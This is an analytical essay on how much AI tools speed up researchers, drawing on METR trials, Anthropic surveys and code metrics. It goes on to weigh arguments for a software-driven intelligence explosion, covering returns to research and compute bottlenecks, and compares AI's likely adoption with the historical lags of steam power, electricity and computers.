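Another way to estimate AI's effect is to measure uplift, the factor by which AI tools speed up people's work. In the most careful measurement, the tools slowed people down. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software, who listed real tasks from projects they had worked on for years. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* reports that the developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and even afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster.

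The developers knew their code very well and were using models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the result is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026. A follow-up in February 2026 found that developers worked about 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI as without it. METR (2026) thinks this is probably too low, mainly because more developers had refused to take part if they had to do some tasks without AI. If the people who benefit most from AI are the most likely to refuse, the measured gain will be smaller. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and found it hard to time developers who ran several AI agents at once. It believes developers had become faster since early 2025, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much faster.

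People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The gap makes sense if people use AI for extra tasks that aren't worth much. Someone who builds a chart in one hour instead of ten has worked ten times as fast, but if they would never have made the chart by hand, they have gained only the value of the chart.

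In a March 2026 survey of Anthropic staff, the median respondent reported a fourfold increase in output from using AI. By October, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The later figures come from informal polls on the messaging service Slack, and METR treats them as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Developers in the 2025 trial didn't notice that AI had slowed them down, so the size of these estimates deserves little trust. Their rapid rise is slightly more trustworthy, if staff exaggerated by a similar factor each time.

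### What can merged code reveal?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 each engineer contributed eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic warns that the increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026), writing for himself and not for METR, tries to work out what the figure implies.

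Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model called Cobb-Douglas, output is then proportional to

code^0.5 × other work^0.5.

Eight times as much code, with the same amount of other work, gives the square root of 8, or 2.83 times as much research.

The model's estimate of overall productivity depends surprisingly little on the elasticity of substitution it assumes between coding and other work. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers who code faster will spend more of their time on the other work. To produce eight times as much code in the hours left for coding, they must code about 23 times as fast, and the time they save makes them 2.75 times as productive overall. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their day coding, so they need to code only about five times as fast, and are 2.9 times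 as productive overall.

The quality of the code matters more. If AI speeds up routine code more than important code, Kwa's estimate of the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI, although that figure is very uncertain. If the same ratio applies at Anthropic, the eightfold increase in code shrinks to 4.4-fold after correction, and the estimated uplift falls to about 2. Including AI's help with tasks other than coding would raise the estimate. Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5, but others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

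The calculation assumes that researchers write extra code only when it is worth their time. Kwa admits that they may also do it because coding with AI is fun. This is a serious weakness, because the developers in METR's trial misjudged whether AI was saving them time. The estimate of 2.5 may therefore be too high.

Here are the main estimates together:

| Evidence | Date | What it measures | Result |
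|---|---|---|---|
| METR's randomised trial | Early 2025 | Speed of experienced developers | 0.84 times (19% longer) |
| METR's follow-up | February 2026 | Speed of developers | 1.04 to 1.2 times, probably too low |
| METR's survey | March 2026 | Self-reported value of work | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Anthropic's staff survey | March 2026 | Self-reported output | 4 times |
| Kwa's inference from code | April to June 2026 | Output per researcher | About 2.5 times |
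| Anthropic's Slack polls | October 2026 | Self-reported productivity | About 12 times |
| METR's assessment | October 2026 | Anthropic's pace of progress compared with 2024–25 | About 2 times |

### From a faster researcher to a faster company

The last row of the table and some of the much higher figures above it can both be right, because AI speeds up only part of the work. A project might need four weeks of a researcher's own work and six weeks of waiting for experiments. If AI makes the researcher 12 times as fast, the four weeks shrink to a third of a week, but the experiments still take six weeks. The project then takes 6.3 weeks instead of ten, which is only 1.6 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast researcher would still need six weeks, a speed-up of 1.7 times.

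Real research is more flexible than this. Researchers with more time can plan better experiments, or choose ones that need less computing power. Greenblatt's formula allows for some of this. With computing power unchanged, it gives these results:

| Uplift for each researcher | Speed-up of research as a whole |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 2.83 times | 1.8 times |
| 3.5 times | 2 times |
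| 12 times | 3.9 times |

Kwa's 2.5 therefore corresponds to an overall speed-up of about 1.7, the same as the AI contribution implied by METR's 80% figure. The agreement is encouraging but partly a coincidence, because Kwa compared the spring of 2026 with 2021 to 2024, while METR compared the autumn with a later period in which staff were already using AI. The Slack polls would imply that research was going almost four times as fast, above METR's high figure of 3. Either the staff overestimated their gains or the rest of the research process slowed their work more than the formula allows for.

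### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates the company's progress. In April 2026 Anthropic said AI was still well short of doubling its pace of progress for a sustained period. In August it reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less sure of this than before because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to measure further improvement.

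METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After reading METR's main assessment, Ajeya Cotra went further, concluding in a comment quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

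On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. The policy applies whether the company observes such an acceleration or only expects it. Anthropic said it had relied on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

The announcement therefore does not mean that AI had already doubled the pace of research. It is compatible with METR's estimates, which imply a multiple of about 1.7. By Greenblatt's formula, raising that to 2 would require individual uplift to rise from about 2.5 to 3.5. In July, Kwa thought this could happen within a year or so.

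## Could AI that improves AI cause an intelligence explosion?

So far, AI has sped up AI research mainly by assisting human researchers. If AI systems could do all the research themselves, each improvement would make them better researchers, and progress might keep speeding up.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that this machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

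"Unquestionably" is too strong, because the argument gives a reason to expect a better machine but not to expect it soon. If each design took twice as long as the one before, the successors might arrive after one year, then two more, then four more. In an intelligence explosion, each round of progress speeds up the next. That happens only if the machines become better designers faster than the design problems become harder.

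### The modern argument

Recent versions of the argument mostly concern software, which here means everything except the chips: algorithms, training methods, data and the tools built around a model. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the argument in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. They hold the number and quality of chips fixed and rely on four premises:

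- AI systems can do every part of AI research as well as people can.
- Their research improves AI software.
- Better software lets the same chips do more research, by running AI researchers that are more numerous, faster or cleverer.
- Further improvements don't become harder to find too quickly.

At the start, the AI only has to match human researchers, not be ultraintelligent, because a company could run so many copies. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's chips could run enough AI agents to do the work of 20 million researchers. The chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and an agent uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low.

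This assumes that expert-level AI needs no more computation to run than today's models. Eth and Davidson warn that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Efficiency gains would then enlarge the workforce.

There is good evidence that research improves software. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. It is less certain that AI will soon do all the research, but Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, think this is possible within a few years. Most of the debate is about the fourth premise.

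### Returns to research

Eth and Davidson illustrate the fourth premise with an AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two AIs need three months to write six papers, and four AIs need four and a half months to write 18, so each doubling takes longer even though the number of AIs keeps growing.

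If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and infinitely many would fit into eight months.

The general version uses a number called the returns to research, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If A is software efficiency and K is all the research done so far, both measured relative to their starting levels, then

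A = K^r.

Once AI does all the research on fixed hardware, K grows at a rate proportional to A. To double A, K must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the workforce is now twice as productive, so the time needed changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r).

When r is 1, every doubling takes equally long. Here are some other values, assuming that the first doubling takes a month:

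| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for infinitely many doublings | Time for a 100,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | Infinite | 33 years |
| 1 | The same | Infinite | 17 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 9.2 months | 7.8 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 3.4 months | 3.4 months |

Progress can be fast for a while even when r is below 1. With r at 0.7, the first five doublings take about ten months and make the software 32 times as efficient. Eth and Davidson think this gain is perhaps similar to the yearly improvement in today's best systems from hardware and software together.

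The starting speed also matters a lot. A 100,000-fold gain within a year requires an r of about 1.07 if the first doubling takes one month, but about 1.33 if it takes two. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency has been doubling roughly every six months, and they guess that full automation would shorten this to a month or two.

Like Roodman's curve for world output, the equation reaches an infinity that could not occur in reality. Any useful calculation takes some minimum number of operations, so a fixed set of chips can do only so much, and r must fall to zero as software approaches that limit. Nobody knows how far away the limit is. Eth and Davidson expect a lot of room for improvement, partly because companies will probably train the first fully automated researchers with far more computation than a human brain performs before adulthood. This suggests training could become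 much more efficient, but it has less bearing on how much computation a trained model needs to run.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) adds that the infinity depends on the exact form of the equation. If A grows at a rate proportional to A × log A, for example, each doubling is shorter than the last and growth is faster than any exponential, but A never reaches infinity. Existing data aren't enough to distinguish such a curve from one that does.

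### How large is r?

Before AI takes over the research, researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort has grown. Epoch AI estimated r at 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4, using image-recognition data from 2012 to 2022. Its central estimates in other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently AI learns from data by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

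*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) extended this to language models. Its central estimates for three fields of AI run from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models. The 90% range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1, while the other two ranges start at 0.73 and 0.38.

They consider the data weak. They estimate research effort from the number of papers published in a field, which leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, language models depend on residual connections, a technique that came largely from work on computer vision. The researchers also had only an average growth rate for software progress and had to assume it was constant.

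Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's spending and staff from 2022 to 2025, when its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If computing power is given two-thirds of the weight, research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. They put the growth in software efficiency at threefold a year, which makes r about 0.96. But Chan and colleagues use a recent estimate that efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, which means it grows about 6.3-fold a year. With the same inputs, that would make r about 1.6. Whether the calculation implies a slowdown or an explosion therefore depends on one poorly measured growth rate.

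These years are a doubtful reference period because computing power was growing very fast throughout them, while the argument assumes fixed hardware. Some software improvements, such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, pay off only at large scale. Researchers may have been picking the easy improvements at each new scale. If so, the historical figures overstate r, because with fixed hardware there would be no new scales.

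Other omissions could make these estimates of r too low. The figures mostly leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and they measure efficiency instead of new abilities. Eth and Davidson think accounting for each of these could double r, giving a range of about 1 to 4. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware. Both adjustments are guesses, and the final range includes both a rapid slowdown and a rapid explosion.

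The figures also mostly measure the cost of training a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of using the model.

Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at the level of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold in about a year and a half. They use a more general equation with a separate number, λ, for the effect of having more researchers at the same time. They set λ to 1.4, the average of the estimates, so doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. However, economists normally assume that λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

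If we keep the same r but set λ to 1, the tenfold increase takes about 23 months, and with λ at 0.5 it takes 44 months. These are still short times, and the calculation starts from today's pace, leaving out any initial jump when millions of AI researchers begin work. But the estimate of a year and a half depends on a figure that is probably an artefact of noisy data.

### Would experiments run short of computing power?

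The most important objection is that AI researchers learn by running experiments, which need chips. If the chips are already in use, a million extra researchers may be left idle.

How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A taxi firm with ten cars gains little from hiring a thousand drivers, so the elasticity between cars and drivers is close to zero. Economists estimate elasticities from how buyers respond to prices. Suppose researchers' pay rises by 10% relative to the price of computing power. If labs respond by using 20% more computing power per researcher, the elasticity is about 2. If they use only 5% more, it is about 0.5.

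In the standard formula, the pace of research is

(½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where C is computing power, L is the amount of human and AI labour, and both are 1 today. The elasticity is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). When it is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. The pace can then never exceed (½)^(1/ρ), however many researchers there are or however clever they become:

| Elasticity of substitution | Highest possible pace, compared with today |
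|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | About 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Epoch AI raised the objection in this form, citing an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. That would limit AI research to about six times its present speed. The limit is lower if computing power gets more than half the weight. According to the economist Parker Whitfill, OpenAI reportedly spent $1 billion on computing power for research in 2024 and $700 million on salaries. With those shares as the weights, the limit is just under four times the present speed.

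An elasticity of exactly 1 sets no limit but makes an explosion harder to start, because research input then rises less than proportionally with labour. The threshold that r has to exceed is therefore 1 divided by labour's share. With the 55% share in Greenblatt's formula, the threshold is 1.8. With Ho and Whitfill's share of a third, it is 3, well above all their central estimates.

### What the labs' own data show

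Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and labs used far more of it per researcher. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which implies that labour can easily replace computing power.

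The result reverses if labs need experiments nearly as large as their biggest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of a large experiment rose faster than pay, yet labs spent a growing share of their money on computing power. This suggests that researchers are a poor replacement for large experiments. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although a negative value is impossible in theory. In that case an explosion would need ideas to become easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

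Neither estimate deserves much trust. Labs don't publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every lab, in every year, used a third as much for research as for training. That assumes the number of large experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, on the other side of the dividing line, when they calculated the price of computing power differently.

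### Replies to the objection

One reply is that the formula gives absurd results for slower researchers. Imagine a world with our computers but with researchers who think a thousand times more slowly. An economist there could set that world's labour and computing power to 1, take the elasticity of 0.7 from manufacturing, and conclude that better researchers could never speed up progress more than sixfold. Our researchers think a thousand times faster than theirs, so by this reasoning the slow world must be progressing at least a sixth as fast as ours, even though planning that takes us three months would take its researchers 250 years.

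This is a good argument against treating a sixfold limit as a law that applies from any starting point, but it is weaker against the claim that the limit applies to us. A defender can say that labs today have bought computing power and talent in sensible proportions, whereas the slow world would have far too little thinking relative to its computing power, so the formula would need different weights there. With today's weights, the formula implies that the slow world's progress is about 200 times slower than ours, which isn't absurd. It also implies that progress would be about four times slower with a tenth as many researchers, but only 2.4 times faster with ten times as many. So Chan and colleagues are probably right that progress would slow dramatically if researchers were ten times fewer or slower, but this doesn't show that adding researchers would help as much.

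Davidson makes several other replies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also for Forethought. The manufacturing estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. These estimates also describe the effect of more workers, not cleverer ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around whichever input has become plentiful.

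The best of these replies is that more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so fixed hardware can run more experiments. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, and these grow with the models. But Davidson points out that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen a lot over ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips. If a shortage of these experiments tightly limited software progress, that progress should have slowed, and it apparently hasn't. This is decent evidence against the most pessimistic estimates. It doesn't rule out a weaker bottleneck, because the number of researchers also grew and may have made up for the shortage.

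Davidson settles on an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, and expects the choice within that range to matter little until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. The choice seems to matter sooner than that. With 1,000 times as much labour, the formula gives a pace about 10 times today's at an elasticity of 0.83 and 32 times at 1. With 100,000 times as much, the pace is 20 times today's at 0.83 and 316 times at 1.

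The elasticity may also change over time. Whitfill suggests that an explosion could begin while labour easily replaces computing power, then fizzle out once it no longer does. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to settle some of these questions, such as giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and measuring how much they discover. Another would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

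### Training time, research taste and data

Even with plenty of computing power, a new model takes time to train. The longest training runs last three months or more, and the AI researchers can't use the next model until it is finished. Ord calls the time for one cycle of AI improving AI the generation time, and shows that progress can't become infinite by any date unless this time shrinks towards zero.

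Even if each generation of AI takes as long to develop as the last, progress over a year could be very fast. Suppose each generation takes three months, and the first doubles the software's efficiency once, the second doubles it twice, the third four times and the fourth eight times. After a year, the software is about 33,000 times as efficient as it was at the start. If each generation doubles efficiency only once, the software is 16 times as efficient.

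Companies could also shorten training. Eth and Davidson explain that if training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company can finish in a third of the time and still put ten times as much effective computation into the model. It can also keep improving an existing model without retraining it from scratch. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion, not prevent it. That seems right if efficiency gains are large, but any gain used to shorten training can't also make the model more capable.

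Research taste may be harder to automate than coding. If people still have to do a tenth of the work without AI's help, research can go at most about ten times as fast, and if they have to do a hundredth, at most a hundred times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how better software both makes automated researchers cheaper to run and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Some tasks always remain for people in this model, so the speed of research depends heavily on how fast that share shrinks.

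There are some signs that AI can learn research taste. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which AI systems sometimes predicted better than human experts which research ideas would work. Better taste could also speed up research a lot. Davidson reports that eight AI researchers were asked how fast progress would be if all their colleagues were as good as the best one, and their median guess was six times as fast. Eight guesses are very weak evidence, but the simple model omits this effect entirely because it assumes a growing number of identical researchers.

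Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, however, models now learn by attempting problems and checking the results. The same approach works for much of AI research, but a model learning biology may have to wait for cells to grow. An intelligence explosion could therefore produce superhuman AI researchers well before it produces AI that is better than experts at everything.

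### How fast and how far?

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, combined guesses about the initial speed-up, the returns to research and how far software is from its limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, from both hardware and software.

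In the paper on computing power, Davidson gave a 10% to 40% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective compute within a year. If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, this gain is five years of progress, and a probability between 20% and 60% would fit the other forecast. The two forecasts agree fairly well, but Davidson worked on both, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

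The estimate of the limits is especially speculative. Davidson asked various people how much more efficient than the brain AI could become, then had others review the answers. In a comment on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, he agrees that the true uncertainty is much wider than the model's range, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more probable. However, higher limits make an explosion larger only if r stays above 1 long enough for AI to approach them.

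All these probabilities apply once AI has automated AI research. An explosion would shorten the time from a Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence, but the probability of one is little help in predicting when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive.

### Slower loops through chips

AI could also improve and expand the hardware it runs on. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, distinguish two hardware loops from the software loop. In one, AI designs better chips, which run more AI. In the other, AI and robots build more chip factories, which make more chips to run AI.

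The returns to research on hardware may be higher than on software. Eth and Davidson report that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. For AI chips between 2006 and 2022, they report about five doublings. They think both estimates may be too high. Both estimates include spending on equipment as well as researchers, so they are hard to compare with the software estimates.

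By the doubling-time formula, an r of 5 would make each doubling take 0.57 times as long as the last. If the first took two years, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than five years. But Chan and colleagues note that hardware improvements usually depend on manufacturing and construction that take years. By contrast, a company can start using better software almost immediately.

*Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) argues that the hardware loops could still produce an explosion if the software loop never starts or soon levels off. That explosion would begin more gradually but could become very fast later. More chips would also relieve the shortage of computing power for experiments, which could restart a stalled software loop.

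## How long would society take to change once capable AI exists?

An intelligence explosion could happen almost entirely inside a few companies' data centres, but the rest of the world would change only as people put the AI to use. Steam power, electricity and computers took decades to come into wide use. Economists call these general-purpose technologies because they keep improving for a long time and are eventually used across most of the economy. They are the usual reference class for how fast AI will spread.

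### How long did earlier technologies take?

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam engines, railways and steamships added to the growth of British output per worker:

| Period | Percentage points added per year |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
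| 1870–1910 | 0.31 |

The gains from steam power were tiny for the first 60 years after Watt's patent and peaked after 80 to 100 years. Watt's engine burned a lot of coal, so water power stayed competitive for many purposes. High-pressure engines used less than half as much coal, but they weren't profitable in textile mills until a better boiler appeared in the early 1840s. The IMF (2025) adds that steam-powered industries were at first too small to raise overall economic growth much.

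The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still drove less than 5% of American factory machinery (Buteau, *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*). *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year.

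Owners had little reason to scrap factories that still worked. In those factories, heavy overhead shafts and belts carried power from a central engine to the machines, and at first many owners just used electric motors to turn the shafts. The large gains came in the 1920s, when new factories were built with a motor for each machine. Without the shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order of the work.

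The surge had other causes besides electricity. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s real industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers hired more carefully and kept workers longer, which David and Wright think reinforced the effect of the new factories. The 40-year lag was therefore partly the result of events particular to the United States.

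David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, compared this delay with the disappointing productivity growth of the computer age. But Crafts thinks people had expected too much of computers. By the figures he uses, information technology added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, which is more than steam ever added in Britain. From 1996 to 2001 it added about 1.8 points a year.

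### Choosing where the clock starts

These histories give very different lags, depending on which events mark the beginning and the end:

| Technology | Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | First engines on sale, 1712 | Strongest gains begin, 1850 | 138 years |
| Steam | Watt's patent, 1769 | Strongest gains begin, 1850 | 81 years |
| Steam | Watt's patent, 1769 | First clear gains, 1830 | 61 years |
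| Electricity | First central power stations, early 1880s | Manufacturing surge, 1919 | Almost 40 years |
| Electricity | Sharp fall in the price of power, 1914–17 | Manufacturing surge, 1919 | 2 to 5 years |
| Computers | First commercial computers, about 1951 | Productivity surge, 1996 | 45 years |
| Computers | Intel's early memory chip and microprocessor, about 1970 | Productivity surge, 1996 | 26 years |

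Whether the lags have shrunk over time depends on the start date chosen for computers. With a 1951 start, the lags are about 80 years for steam, 40 for electricity and 45 for computers, so there is no consistent downward trend. With a 1970 start, which David used according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, the computer lag is only about 26 years. The lags then seem to shrink, and one might expect AI's to be shorter still. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, also singles out steam and electricity as the cases with substantial lags.

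The same problem arises with AI. Its clock could start with deep learning in 2012, with ChatGPT in 2022, or with the arrival of very capable AI, supposing for the sake of example that this happens in 2030:

| Lag taken as normal | From 2012 | From 2022 | From 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 years | 2038 | 2048 | 2056 |
| 40 years | 2052 | 2062 | 2070 |
| 81 years | 2093 | 2103 | 2111 |

The dates differ by up to 73 years even if everyone agrees on what AI can do and when.

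The best starting point depends on what caused the delay. Engineers spent much of steam's 81 years improving the engine, and the strongest gains began within about ten years of the better boiler. Electricity's big gains came within five years of cheap power. If "capable AI" means AI that can already do most jobs at an acceptable price, the technical part of the delay is over by definition, and counting another 81 years from that date would count that part twice.

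The shortest lags are probably too short for AI, however. By the time power became cheap, factory owners had used electric motors for decades and engineers knew how to design factories around them. Businesses will have some experience with AI by 2030, but much less.

### Why "normal technology" would take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades. They describe this as the median outcome but don't give probabilities. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" here doesn't mean minor.

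"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of new AI methods, the development of applications, and adoption, because each has its own obstacles. A language model is a method, and a code editor built on it is an application. Adoption begins with individuals learning to use the application and continues as organisations, laws and habits adapt to it.

Turning a method into a useful application takes time because a system can do well in tests and still be unreliable. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of their essay, repeats its example of a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Some products can also improve only through use. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, took only hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human, while self-driving cars needed two decades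 of development and road trials.

Adoption then goes as fast as people learn. According to one study, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study put the gain in labour productivity at 0.125% to 0.875%. Both ends of these ranges imply that AI raised productivity by about 25% in the hours when people used it. At that rate, using AI in every working hour would raise total productivity by only 25%, so both the quality of the tools and their slow spread limited AI's effect in 2024.

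In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later restatement, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect slow effects even if AI capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They also warn against confusing access with use, noting that almost a year after ChatGPT's reasoning models came out, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. They say the hardest changes require collective action, and give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology.

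*Lab vs. Life* suggests two reasons why society might adopt AI quickly. AI may be flexible enough to fit into existing jobs, whereas factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors. A few bold companies or countries might also adopt it quickly and outcompete the rest. Both reasons are plausible, and the second doesn't require most organisations to change, since new ones could replace them. Both are weaker in hospitals or aviation, where regulators and the fear of lawsuits hold back everyone.

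Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is also partly a recommendation. They think people should stay in control of AI, and some of the delay they expect comes from society choosing to be careful. They accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, but they doubt self-improvement would remove obstacles outside the lab.

### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think AI will more likely than not produce a century's worth of technological progress within a decade. That decade begins when AI systems can collectively do as much research thinking as all human researchers combined. They expect AI to reach that point within twenty years.

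"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" estimates that the computing power needed to run an AI of a given ability falls tenfold each year, while the computing power available for running AI grows 2.5-fold. Together, these trends imply that AI research effort grows 25-fold each year, compared with about 4% for human research effort. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would therefore start growing far faster than it ever has.

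Technology would advance more slowly than that because ideas get harder to find. In their model, fitting a century of technological progress into a decade requires research effort to rise 600-fold. A rough calculation shows why. If effort grew by 4% a year for a century, the total would be about 1,260 times this year's effort. Doing that much in ten years means averaging 126 times this year's level. If effort grows at a constant rate from its present level, it must end about 850 times higher.

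Their conservative scenario easily exceeds this. Even if the largest training runs stop growing, they expect AI research effort to grow fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. Duplicated work would raise the requirement. If doubling the effort at any one time made progress only 41% faster, the required increase would be roughly 25,000-fold instead of 850-fold, which is still far below ten million. The argument therefore leaves a lot of room for error, as long as more thinking can keep speeding up research.

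That assumption is the weak point, because research also needs experiments, equipment and time. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising their requirement to a 10,000-fold increase, but extra thinking may not be able to make up for missing experiments at all. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones models research as a set of tasks that can't easily replace one another. Suppose AI starts out as cost-effective as people at a share γ of these tasks and then becomes infinitely good at them. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and a fixed budget, research initially becomes faster by a factor of

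(1 ÷ (1 − γ))².

If AI could do half of a field's research tasks, research would be four times as fast. It would be ten times as fast at 68% of tasks and a hundred times as fast at 90%. The share of each field's work that AI can do therefore matters more than how well AI does it.

#### Which century?

MacAskill and Moorhouse use as their baseline the rate of progress from 1925 to 2025, the century of penicillin, nuclear weapons and the internet. This is a high standard, because fitting that century's rise in American incomes into a decade would require growth of about 20% a year. If new technology raised incomes as quickly as researchers produced it, their forecast would meet the lower end of Cotra's definition of transformative AI.

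The claim would be much weaker if it referred to an earlier century. By Crafts' figures, British output relative to labour and capital rose by only about 45% between 1760 and 1860. According to David and Wright, the same measure rose by 22% in the American private economy in the 1920s alone, a gain that had taken Britain about 77 years from 1760. In American manufacturing it rose by 76% that decade, more than Britain's gain over the whole century.

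#### What can AI compress?

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest acceleration in fields that advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and a smaller one in particle physics and drug development. They argue that overall progress is an average across fields, so enough progress in mathematics and computing could make up for no progress in medicine.

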